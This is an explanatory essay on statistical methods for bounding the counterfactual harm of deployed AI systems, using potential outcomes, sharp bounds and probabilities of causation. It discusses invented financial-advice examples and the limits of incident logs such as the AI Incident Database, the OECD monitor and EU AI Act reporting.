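# Bounding the harm caused by a deployed AI system when incident reports are incomplete

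## What counterfactual harm is and why data give only a range for it

The counterfactual harm of an AI system is the harm that happens with the system in use and would not have happened without it. Suppose a person asks an AI assistant about a pension, moves the money on its advice and loses a fifth of it. The loss is counterfactual harm if the person would have kept the money without the assistant. It is not counterfactual harm if a newspaper column or a relative would have prompted the same move, even if the assistant's advice was bad. Courts and epidemiologists have long asked whether harm would have happened without a particular drug or other exposure.

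A company can count the users who lost money after using an AI feature, but not how many of them would have lost money anyway, because that depends on what would have happened without the feature. An analyst can often use the available records to find the lowest and highest possible number of users who lost money because of the feature. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods for this since the late 1980s, mostly for job training, medical trials and product liability, and the same reasoning applies to AI features.

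### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an AI assistant has a feature that gives financial advice. The feature is available to 1,000,000 people, and 300,000 of them choose to use it. Using the feature is the exposure (X=1), and not using it is the alternative (X=0). The harm event (Y=1) is a financial loss above a set size within 90 days, whatever its cause.

| | People | Losses that complete follow-up would show | Losses in the company's incident log |
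|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300,000 | 30,000 (10%) | 3,000 |
| Non-users | 700,000 | 28,000 (4%) | 560 |

The company also runs a trial on a random sample of the same million people and randomly assigns the feature to some of them. In the trial, 5% of the people who get the feature have a loss, compared with 4% of those who don't.

### Potential outcomes and response types

Each person in the example has two potential outcomes. Y1 is the outcome with the feature and Y0 is the outcome without it; each equals 1 for a loss and 0 for no loss. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) described this approach, which he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin, and defined the effect of a cause on one person as the difference between the two outcomes. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

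A second test on the same person reveals the missing outcome only if the outcome does not depend on when the test takes place and the first exposure does not affect the second. Neither assumption can be checked conclusively. In Holland's example, flicking a light switch on and then off shows both outcomes for one room only if the light was not already flickering by itself. Most people will grant both assumptions for a light switch, but they are absurd for someone who has just lost their savings, since that person now has less money and is more cautious. Rerunning the assistant on the same question does not help either, because even if it gives a different answer, we still cannot see what the person would have done with that answer.

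Two outcomes with two possible values each give four response types. The table lists them, along with two imaginary populations, A and B, that differ in how common each type is.

| Response type | Y1 (with the feature) | Y0 (without it) | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 1 | 0 | 1% | 5% |
| Spared | 0 | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Harmed either way | 1 | 1 | 4% | 0% |
| Safe either way | 0 | 0 | 95% | 91% |

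The company's trial would give the same results in both populations. With the feature, the people who have a loss are those it harms and those who would have a loss either way, who together make up 5% of each population. Without it, the people who have a loss are those the feature would have spared and those who would have a loss either way, who together make up 4%. Yet in a million people, the feature would harm 10,000 in population A and 50,000 in population B, where it would also spare 40,000 others a loss. Any mixture of A and B would fit the trial equally well, so from the trial alone, the share harmed could be anywhere from 1% to 5%.

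The trial does settle the net effect, which is the risk of a loss if everyone had the feature minus the risk if no one had it. This is one percentage point and equals the share harmed minus the share spared. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, derives the same identity and illustrates it with an imaginary school programme. The programme's average effect is close to zero, although between 12% and 23% of pupils gain from it and others lose about as much. An average near zero is compatible with no effect on anyone or with large effects that cancel out.

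### Three gaps in the data, and sampling error

Even the best possible data can't show what would have happened to the same person under the other condition. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) describes this gap in terms of margins. A trial fixes the margins, which are how common losses are with the treatment and without it, but not how the two outcomes go together within one person. An example from the computer scientists Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl shows why this matters even for a single case. Bob goes to nine in ten of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from nine in ten of those she skips. If both are at home tonight, how likely is it that Bob would have gone if Ann had? If his exceptions come from illness, the answer is 90%. If they come from quarrels, in which he does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because he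 would have gone without her tonight if they had quarreled. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013), a 1994 paper that went online in 2013, concludes that the answer depends on the mechanism behind the exceptions as well as on the frequencies.

Another gap arises because people choose whether to use the feature. In the example, 10% of users and 4% of non-users have losses, a difference of six percentage points, while the trial puts the net effect at one point. Users must therefore differ from non-users, either in their risk without the feature or in how it affects them, but usage data alone can't distinguish these explanations. Without a trial, the net effect could be anywhere between −29.8 and +70.2 points, because nobody knows how the 700,000 non-users would have fared with the feature or how the 300,000 users would have fared without it. Charles Manski's *Identification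 Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992) shows that, for any yes-or-no outcome, such data halve the range of possible effects but never establish whether the effect is positive or negative.

A trial removes this gap because it assigns the treatment at random instead of letting people choose it. Combining a trial with usage records requires an assumption, which Deja states explicitly, that a person's outcome with the treatment is the same whether they chose it or were assigned it. This assumption is doubtful for financial advice because people who never asked for advice may ignore it. The trial would then understate the feature's effect on people who sought advice.

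Selective recording adds a second problem. The company's log holds one in ten of the users' losses and one in fifty of the non-users'. Anyone who took the log for a full record would find losses 12.5 times as common among users, when the true ratio is 2.5. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, warned against confusing selective recording with self-chosen use. Selective recording hides outcomes that happened, whereas self-chosen use leaves researchers without the outcomes of choices that nobody made, even if they saw everything that happened. Both problems can occur in the same dataset. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Bound Counterfactual Inference from Observational, Biased and Randomised Data*, start from an artificial drug study in which patients chose their own treatment. They then delete the records of treated men and untreated women, which make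 up half of the observational data, and model the deletion separately.

The remedies differ accordingly. Better follow-up repairs selective recording, and random assignment repairs self-chosen use. Neither touches the unseen outcome.

None of these gaps is sampling error, which comes from studying some people instead of all of them. Manski (1992) distinguishes statistical problems, which a sample of unlimited size would remove, from identification problems, which would remain even then. With 10,000 people in each arm of the company's trial, the usual 95% margin of error on the one-point difference would be about 0.6 points, and with 100,000 in each arm it would be about 0.2. A bigger trial would estimate the two ends of the 1%-to-5% range more precisely, but it would not narrow the range. This matters for AI products because a company can enrol 100,000 users in an afternoon and get a very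 precise estimate that still answers a narrower question than the one it asked.

### Partial identification and sharp bounds

A quantity is partially identified when even unlimited data of the given kind would fix only a range for it, the ends of which are called bounds. Manski's 1988 paper gives a real example. Researchers in Minneapolis interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later to learn how many had found a home. They traced 64, of whom 21 had found one. Manski assumed nothing about the 42 missing men. If none of them had found a home, the proportion would be 21 out of 106, and if all of them had, it would be 63 out of 106, so the answer lies between 20% and 59%. A single estimate of 33%, or 21 out of 64, would require assuming that the missing men fared like those who were traced. The researchers traced only 14 of 31 women, and the range for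 women was wider, from 10% to 65%. The width of each range equals the proportion of people the researchers failed to trace, which shows how much better tracing would narrow it.

These bounds are not a confidence interval. The company's trial gives no reason to think the share harmed is more likely to be 3%, the middle of the range, than 1% or 5%.

Bounds are sharp when no narrower range follows from the same data and assumptions. The range from 1% to 5% is sharp for the trial because, for each value in it, one can write down a population, as with A and B, that would produce exactly the trial's results. A range from 0% to 5% would also contain the truth but would be wider than necessary. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, uses the term *outer region* for a valid but loose range like this. It shows that an analyst can produce one by accident even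 in a simple missing-data problem, because limits that are sharp at each point of a distribution, taken one at a time, are too loose for the distribution as a whole. With a loose range, a reader cannot tell how much of the uncertainty comes from the data and how much from the analyst's method. A sharp range can still be too wide to use, and it can shrink when someone adds another dataset or assumption.

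### How the field developed

The term "partial identification" became common only in the early 2000s, but the idea is much older. In 1854 the logician George Boole suggested what statisticians now call Fréchet bounds, the limits on how often two events occur together when one knows only how often each occurs. The range from 1% to 5% is an application of these bounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes scattered later results in sociology and epidemiology, and dates formal analysis from Manski's work of 1989.

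Manski suggested in 1992 that these simple bounds took so long to appear partly because of habit. Social scientists wanted single answers and assumed that bounds would be hard to estimate and too wide to be useful. They also worked mainly with averages of quantities such as wages, which have no natural upper limit, so missing data can leave the average with no bounds at all. Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a harm event occurred, do not have this problem.

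*Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1989), a working paper published in a journal the following year, extended the argument from missing survey answers to the effects of treatments. Balke and Pearl then made bounding a routine calculation. They treated the shares of the response types as unknowns, wrote each observed frequency as a sum of some of those shares, and had a computer search for the smallest and largest values of the target consistent with those sums. When the target is also a sum of shares, this is linear programming, a standard technique that finds the true minimum and maximum. For trials in which some participants ignore their assignment, the resulting bounds were tighter than Manski's.

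Their paper also contains an invented lawsuit. A firm mails free samples of an antacid called PeptAid to a random tenth of a city's households, and researchers record who received a sample, who took the antacid and who had an ulcer within a month. Balke and Pearl's bounds show that taking it lowers the average risk of an ulcer by between 15 and 23 percentage points. A man who received the sample, took it and developed an ulcer sues the firm. The bounds also show that at least 93% of people with his history would have had no ulcer without the antacid, so it injured nearly everyone in his position even though it protects the city on average. Balke and Pearl chose the numbers to make these two results conflict, so the example doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. It does show that bounds with so few assumptions can be narrow enough to matter, contrary to an old belief.

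Tian and Pearl (2013; first published in 2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, gave formulas for sharp bounds on the quantities that matter most in attribution. These include the share of people harmed and the probability that someone who was exposed and suffered the harm event would have escaped it without the exposure. They also showed that combining a trial with usage data can narrow a range further than either does alone. Their formulas cover exposures and outcomes with two values. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that a single formula gives sharp bounds for any number of values, which would let an analyst grade losses by size or compare several versions of a feature.

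### The order of work

Manski advised in 1992 starting with what the data alone allow and only then asking what each assumption adds. For a deployed AI system, the analyst must first choose which quantity to estimate. The net effect, the share of people harmed and the number of past losses the feature caused can differ widely, and people who leave the choice unstated end up arguing about different quantities. The analyst must then assess the records by asking who could enter the trial, whose outcomes the usage data cover, and how losses get into the log.

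The following sections derive bounds from the trial and the usage data, first assuming that every loss is known. They then account for unreported losses, and after that for the harder case in which the records cover only harmed people. Once the formulas are settled, the analyst computes the bounds from several finite datasets at once and adds the sampling error. Only then does the analyst introduce stronger assumptions and new data, so that a reader can see how much each one narrows the range. Finally, the analyst decides whether the range is good enough for the purpose at hand to use in place of a single estimate.

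## Choosing which harm quantity to bound

An analyst who could see everyone's response type would still have to decide what to count. The table below shows one of the many populations that fit both the company's trial and its complete usage data.

| Response type | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Spared | 2,000 | 13,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmed either way | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
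| Safe either way | 268,000 | 667,000 | 935,000 |

The 5,000 non-users in the top row were not harmed, but they would have had a loss if they had used the feature.

### Five quantities and who needs them

| Quantity | In symbols | In this population |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect | P(Y1=1) − P(Y0=1) | 5% − 4% = 1 percentage point |
| Share harmed | P(Y1=1, Y0=0) | 2.5% |
| Share spared | P(Y1=0, Y0=1) | 1.5% |
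| Probability of necessity (PN) | P(Y0=0, given X=1 and Y=1) | 20,000 / 30,000 = 67% |
| Attributable count | PN × number of users with a loss | 20,000 |

A product team deciding whether to switch the feature on for everyone needs the net effect. A regulator will often also need the share of people harmed and the share spared, because the gains and losses fall on different people, and those harmed may be the least able to bear it.

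A claimant has already had a loss and wants to know whether it would have happened anyway. The relevant quantity is PN, which describes users with a loss as a group. Two in three of them would have escaped it without the feature. A public-health body, or anyone else adding up the damage so far, needs the attributable count, which is those 20,000 users. A ban would have reduced the total number of users with a loss by only 18,000, because 2,000 others would have had a loss without the feature.

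*From Plausible to Causal* (2026) also matches quantities to the people who would use them, here those who govern online communities. It contrasts PN with the probability of sufficiency, the chance that someone who had neither the exposure nor the harm event would have had the event if exposed. In the example, 5,000 of the 672,000 non-users without a loss (0.7%) would have had one with the feature. A team considering turning the feature on for people who had not asked for it would want that figure.

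PN also depends on which group the analyst compares the claimant with. Suppose 30,000 users had a loss. Of the 10,000 who were first-time investors, 9,000 would otherwise have avoided it, as would 11,000 of the other 20,000. PN is then 90% for a first-time investor, 55% for anyone else, and 67% for all these users together. In *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure*, Corradi and Musio (2018) warn that the choice of group can change the conclusion considerably, and propose making it with a statistical test rather than the analyst's judgment.

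### When the net effect is zero

Suppose the company revises the feature and runs a new trial, in which 4% of people have a loss with the feature and 4% have a loss without it. Two very different populations fit that result, as with populations A and B.

| Response type | Population C | Population D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 0% | 4% |
| Spared | 0% | 4% |
| Harmed either way | 4% | 0% |
| Safe either way | 96% | 92% |

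The product team could reasonably treat C and D alike, but a regulator could not if the 4% harmed in D were mostly pensioners and the 4% spared were mostly people with decades left to earn. Breaking the trial results down by age would show that pattern, but no breakdown could separate the two groups if they were alike on every characteristic the company had recorded.

### Harm compared with what?

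All five quantities compare the feature with an alternative, but "without the feature" can refer to several different alternatives. Only the 4% in the top row below comes from the company's trial, and the other risks are additional made-up numbers.

| Alternative (X=0) | Risk of a loss with the alternative | Net effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever people do without the feature | 4% | +1 point |
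| The company's earlier model | 6% | −1 point |
| A search engine | 5% | 0 |
| A human adviser | 3% | +2 points |

The feature is harmful on average, harmless or an improvement, depending on which row is used as the baseline. The baseline also determines whether a single user's loss counts as counterfactual harm. If the earlier model would have recommended the same pension transfer and a human adviser would have advised against it, the loss is counterfactual harm compared with the adviser but not compared with the earlier model.

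The right row depends on the decision. A team choosing between versions would naturally compare the new model with the earlier one, while a claimant who says the advice fell below a professional standard would compare it with a competent adviser's. A regulator deciding whether to allow the feature at all would start with what people do without it. An ordinary trial makes only this last comparison, and its control group includes people who search the web, ask a relative or use a rival's chatbot. Comparing the feature with any other alternative requires a trial with a separate group for that alternative.

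If two companies' assistants would each have given the same bad advice, removing only one would have prevented nothing, so neither causes counterfactual harm, even though together they may cause a great deal. A regulator worried about the whole class of products has to compare against a world without any of them, and no single company's trial can show what that world would look like.

### The event, the window and the grade

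The harm event needs a time limit and a threshold, and both affect the count. Suppose a loss would have happened on day 100 without the feature, but the feature makes it happen on day 80. That loss is counterfactual harm in a 90-day window but not in a 120-day one. A short window also misses slow damage, such as a pension locked into a bad fund that fails two years later. It is sensible to choose the window before seeing the results and to report the count for a longer window as well.

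If harm is defined by a threshold, all losses on the same side of it count the same, however much they differ in severity. For example, if the threshold is a fifth of someone's savings, advice that turns a 19% loss into a 21% loss counts as harm, but advice that turns a 21% loss into a 90% loss does not.

Grading the outcome helps, but the analyst must then say which change matters. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines PN for graded outcomes as the chance that, without the exposure, the outcome would have been different, would have been lower, or would have been at one particular level. It uses American data on job training as an example, with income in three grades (none, up to $2,650 and above $2,650). Among trainees in the top grade, between 17% and 88% would have had a lower income without the training,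 but between 0% and 68% would have had none. A claimant with a severe loss must likewise choose between "I would have lost less" and "I would have lost nothing", which have different probabilities and probably deserve different compensation.

Grades bring a trap of their own when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, built a tuberculosis example to show it:

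- Without treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an infection that resists strong drugs.
- Weak antibiotics cure a sixth, without side effects, and leave the rest with an infection that resists only weak drugs.

Resistant infection is a better outcome than death but a worse one than latent infection. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. In the same way, a company that compares each model only with the one before it could approve a series of releases and end with one that leaves most users worse off than having no assistant.

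Comparing every option with the same alternative prevents these circles. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove more generally that circles can arise when the comparison changes with the pair of options on offer, but not when each option is scored against one fixed set of potential outcomes. When harm is a yes-or-no event, giving equal weight to the share harmed and the share spared also avoids circles, because the difference between those shares equals the difference between the two options' risks.

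### Richens, Beard and Thompson's definition

Philosophers commonly hold that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula that an AI system could use when choosing what to do. It compares the action taken with a default action:

harm = Σ P(the default would have led to y*, given what happened) × max(0, U(default, y*) − U(action, y))

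y is the actual outcome, y* ranges over the outcomes the default might have produced, and U is how good each outcome is for the person. The "max" counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, so benefits to some people cannot cancel harm to others. If a loss is worth 0, no loss is worth 1 and the default is not using the feature, the formula gives PN for a user who has had a loss. Averaged over people randomly given the feature, it gives the share harmed.

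Their main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so their net effect is the same. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of those killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

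Another example from the same paper resembles the financial assistant. Alice has invested $80, and an AI system can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. A system that penalises variable returns never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, and may cancel the investment instead. It treats market swings that would have happened anyway as if it had caused them. Depending on the size of the penalty, a system that penalises counterfactual harm makes the trade, leaves the investment alone, or enlarges it, and it never lowers Alice's expected return.

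"Counterfactual Harm" also proves a general result about factual objectives, which score an action only by its circumstances and actual outcome. Under mild conditions, for every factual objective, there is some change in how actions affect outcomes that would make a system pursuing that objective cause needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would do at least as much expected good with less harm. Retraining the system in the changed environment does not prevent this. An objective that explicitly penalizes counterfactual harm never has this fault.

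The proof shows that a bad environment exists for every factual objective, but not how common such environments are. The remedy also needs a causal model that data alone cannot supply. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues find a dose that cuts harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit. That calculation assumes a patient's random variation would be the same at every dose, which no trial can check. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that behaviour alone does not reveal how much harm a system's internal model predicts from its actions, so watching an AI system would not show whether it was avoiding harm in this sense.

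### Objections to counting response types

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued for more than two decades that causal inference can do without pairs of potential outcomes. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), he and Stephen Senn call using such pairs in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided." If a trial finds that 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it, the share harmed by the treatment could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. Dawid and Senn doubt that this share has a true value, since a person has a fixed outcome under each option only if the world is fully deterministic. They also object on ethical grounds that treating whenever the net effect is favourable produces the most recoveries, so any rule that decides differently must leave more people ill.

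This objection does not apply to the net effect, either overall or within any group the analyst can identify. It does rule out the share harmed, the share spared, PN and the attributable count, unless the analyst accepts fixed response types, at least as a working assumption. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) uses fixed response types this way, as a device for reasoning about individuals.

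The ethical point is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a harm caused and a harm prevented weigh the same, which is disputed. It also concerns choices about future patients, while a claimant asks about a loss that has already happened, a question we can't answer from the net effect alone. Dawid himself has worked on bounds for this kind of question, as Corradi and Musio describe.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether medicine means counterfactual harm when it tells doctors to do no harm. A doctor who chooses between two treatments with equal average results has met the usual standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the other. They propose "interventionist harm", which they define as giving a patient a treatment with worse expected results for people like them. Experiments can measure this, whereas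 nobody can check afterwards whether a policy based on how each patient would respond to every treatment worked. A policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will, in general, let more people die.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl replied with an example in which only the counterfactual analysis seemed to find harm. In a trial, a drug lowers men's risk of death by 28 percentage points, but combining the trial with records of men who chose for themselves shows that the drug would kill 21% of men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that the same combined data give the net effect separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would decline it. The drug lowers the risk by 70 points in the first group and raises it by 70 in the second, so an interventionist analysis also detects the harm and shows which group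 suffers it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, with such data, the two approaches always agree on whether there is detectable harm.

I find no quarrel with that proof, but agreement about whether harm exists is not agreement about how much.

In the advice example, the net effect is 6 points among users and about −1 point among non-users, so harm among users appears under both approaches. We need the response types to distinguish the 20,000 losses the feature caused from the net figure of 18,000.

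Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, object to weighting harms more heavily than benefits. In their example, someone must play with a gun that kills one time in six, but can switch to one that kills one time in seven. If the two guns are independent, switching "kills" the player with probability 5/42 and "saves" them with probability 6/42. Under a rule that counts each harm twice as heavily as each benefit, the player should keep the deadlier gun, which is absurd. If the guns are replaced with two snakebite antidotes that fail in people with different genetic conditions, the numbers stay the same, but hesitating to switch is no longer absurd because switching sacrifices particular people to save others.

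Koch and colleagues reply that such a rule is coherent because it satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice when preferences are defined over all the potential outcomes. Whether it is reasonable depends on the setting. With the same odds, a judge might decline to impose cash bail that prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of another 12%.

This answers the objection that the rule is incoherent, but not the objection that it is untestable. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) analyzes rules that a trial can evaluate without knowing how one person's outcomes under the different options are related. It shows that when there are only two options, each of these rules ranks policies the same way as some ordinary rule. So if the choice is between the feature and no feature, a rule averse to counterfactual harm must depend on something the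 trial cannot measure in order to rank policies differently from every ordinary rule.

An upper limit on the share of people harmed can be enough to justify a treatment, even when the exact share is unknown, as Watson and Beckers (2026) note in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. In one of Dawid and Senn's own examples, the limit is low enough to justify treatment even for someone who requires the benefits to be more than three times the harms.

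### When outcomes are partly random

Like the guns, many AI assistants involve chance. They generate their words partly at random, so the same person asking the same question might get good advice one time and bad advice another. With the feature, that person has a probability of a loss rather than a fixed outcome. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026), a review of causal quantities, notes that probabilities of causation need new or extended definitions in this case.

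Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid in rejecting the assumption that hidden factors always determine the outcome, but argues that counterfactual questions still have answers. In his view, once a model includes every real cause, any remaining variation is pure chance, and the outcomes with and without the exposure are independent of each other. He says people can build such a complete model for computer programs, including AI systems. A model of financial losses would also have to cover the user and the market, which is much harder.

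Watson and Beckers work out that if there are no hidden causes, PN equals the chance that an unexposed person has no harm event. Suppose everyone in the example has the same risk of a loss, 5% with the feature and 4% without it, and chance alone decides who has one. PN is then 96%, and the share harmed is 5% × 96%, or 4.8%. But a feature that left the risk at 4% would also have a PN of 96%, and a share harmed of 3.8%, because a person who had a loss would usually avoid it if chance decided again. With fixed response types, both quantities would be zero for a feature that had no effect on anyone.

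When outcomes are partly random, PN, the share harmed and the attributable count can still be used, but their meaning changes, and a high value is no longer evidence that the feature raised anyone's risk. Analysts who expect a large random element should also report the net effect, which means the same thing whether or not outcomes are random. They should compare the other three quantities with the values an ineffective feature would produce.

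Treating outcomes as fixed or random does not change the basic bounds. Watson and Beckers prove that both views allow exactly the same combinations of exposure and potential outcomes, so Tian and Pearl's assumption-free formulas hold for both. The choice matters when an analyst adds assumptions. For example, monotonicity, the assumption that the feature never prevents a loss in anyone, is hard to believe if outcomes depend partly on luck, because someone who would have had a loss without the feature might have avoided it by luck with the feature.

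## Judging what incident logs, usage data and A/B tests can show

After choosing a quantity, the analyst must find out how the available records were produced. For a deployed AI system, these are usually incident logs, usage data and A/B tests, in which a company gives one version of a product to a random group of users and another version to the rest. The invented company's sources all cover the same million people and count the same event, but real sources rarely match so well. A public log may draw on worldwide news while a test covers two weeks of one company's traffic, and each leaves out different people. If the reasons for these omissions are related to the exposure, the harm event or their causes, the result is selection bias.

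### How a case gets into an incident log

The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began building in 2018, is roughly an edited archive of press reports. People submit news stories, court filings and official notices, and an editor decides whether each one describes a new incident, adds to an old one or falls outside the database's scope. The rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), include a causal test of whether the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI system.

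This test is looser than the one for counterfactual harm. Suppose a mother pays a ransom after hearing a clone of her daughter's voice. Her case meets the test because nobody would have defrauded her in that way without the software. But the same gang might still have defrauded her with an ordinary phone call, in which case the loss was not counterfactual harm. The editor also has to rely on published accounts. Atherton and McGregor stress that the database records allegations without establishing whether they are true, so an entry means that a source alleged harm and an editor found the AI system's role plausible.

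Some entries record near misses, which qualify if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a transfer to a fraudster. The number of victims per entry also varies widely. For May to July 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one incident in which a man in Indore lost about $2,000 to a voice-cloning scam, and another in which an automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake.

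The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger log with very little human labour. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the events in which AI caused harm ("incidents") or plausibly could ("hazards"), write the summaries and merge similar cases.

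The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,533 entries in early December 2026, up from about 18,434 in mid-October, or some 24 new entries a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents in the three months to the end of July, reaching Incident 1618. At its current rate, the OECD monitor adds that many entries in about six days.

Much of the difference between incident logs comes from what each one includes. The OECD's entries for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Both are labelled "hazard", and each adds one to the headline total. That total is therefore not a count of harms, because it includes forecasts and press releases.

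The choice of log can therefore shape a study before any analysis begins. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from a public repository called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers coded which kinds of failure occurred with which kinds of harm and sensibly made no causal claims. For 112 of the incidents, they could not tell from the published accounts what type of harm the child had suffered.

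### Duplicates, delay and attention

Automatic grouping tends to split stories that run for more than a few days. The OECD's system adds articles to an event for four days, and according to its documentation, later articles are likely to become separate events. A story can also be split within a single day. In October 2026, the G7 finance ministers agreed to rehearse their response to AI-driven cyberattacks, and the OECD's monitor listed the plan twice on the same day, once by itself and once together with an unrelated admission by Tencent. The AI Incident Database has human editors to catch duplicates, but its rules deliberately allow some double counting. For example, a fraud campaign can have its own entry alongside entries for individual frauds within it.

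Reporting delays distort trends by making the most recent months look safer than they were. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, examined 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. Some cases take far longer, such as the wrongful arrest of a Maryland woman in June 2021, which the database added in the middle of 2026. If a company cites a fall in last quarter's incidents, the fall may only reflect this delay.

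Incident counts also depend on what gets attention, including from editors. The mid-2026 batch has a cluster of cases from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The OECD partly corrects for attention by reporting incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. But the volume of AI news may grow faster or slower than use of the systems. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention while others fade or come and go.

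Abraham and colleagues note that a raw count combines how often each use causes harm, how much use there is, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. They give an example of readers forgetting this. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed it to a "study". The claim may well be true, but press reports without a denominator could not establish it.

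### Who is missing from the logs

English-language stories, rich countries, famous companies and spectacular events are probably over-represented in the database, as Atherton and McGregor acknowledge. Harm inside private organisations, or harm that looks like ordinary administration, tends to be missing. Most of the invented company's losses would be missing too. In the population described earlier, the feature caused a loss for 20,000 users, but each of them would see only an investment that went badly. Reporters would have no event to write about, and the database's rules normally exclude aggregate findings that nobody can trace to particular events. Logs are weakest for common, moderate harms with many possible causes, which are also the hardest to attribute.

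The person harmed is often not the person who used the system. MIT's charts of the AI Incident Database show that about half of the incidents are tagged as intentional harm, with fraud and manipulation prominent among them. In a deepfake scam, the fraudster uses the AI tool, and the victim may never have used one. A rate per user would then divide the harm to one group by the size of another. The analyst has to redefine exposure, perhaps as receiving a scam call that used a cloned voice, but almost nobody knows how many people have received such a call.

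Developers could fill many of these gaps because they hold the complaints and the conversations, but they have legal reasons not to. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that claimants need a written record of harm and that courts can order a company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending. McGregor advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability. That may well make products safer, but it leaves outsiders with even fewer recorded incidents to count.

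Many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". An investigator should ask for these by name, because a company can truthfully say it has very few recorded harms while holding many complaints.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could in principle replace this patchwork, at least for serious harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of a list of harms (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The provider must report it immediately after establishing a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). Normally the provider has at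 most 15 days to report, counted from when it, or in some cases the organisation using the system, learns of the incident.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) began a consultation on how to read these words. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary of the draft, a violation of fundamental rights would count only if the interference was significant and large-scale. The seriousness of property damage would depend on its economic impact, its permanence and the cultural importance of what was damaged. A provider could send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

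Requiring a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, rather than proof, is a good rule for catching dangers early. But because the provider reports the cases in which it suspects its own system, the log will contain a larger proportion of harm caused by the system than the full set of harm events does. If investigators confirm the cause in 80% of reported cases, it would be a mistake to apply that figure to the unreported ones, many of which went unreported because the cause was unclear.

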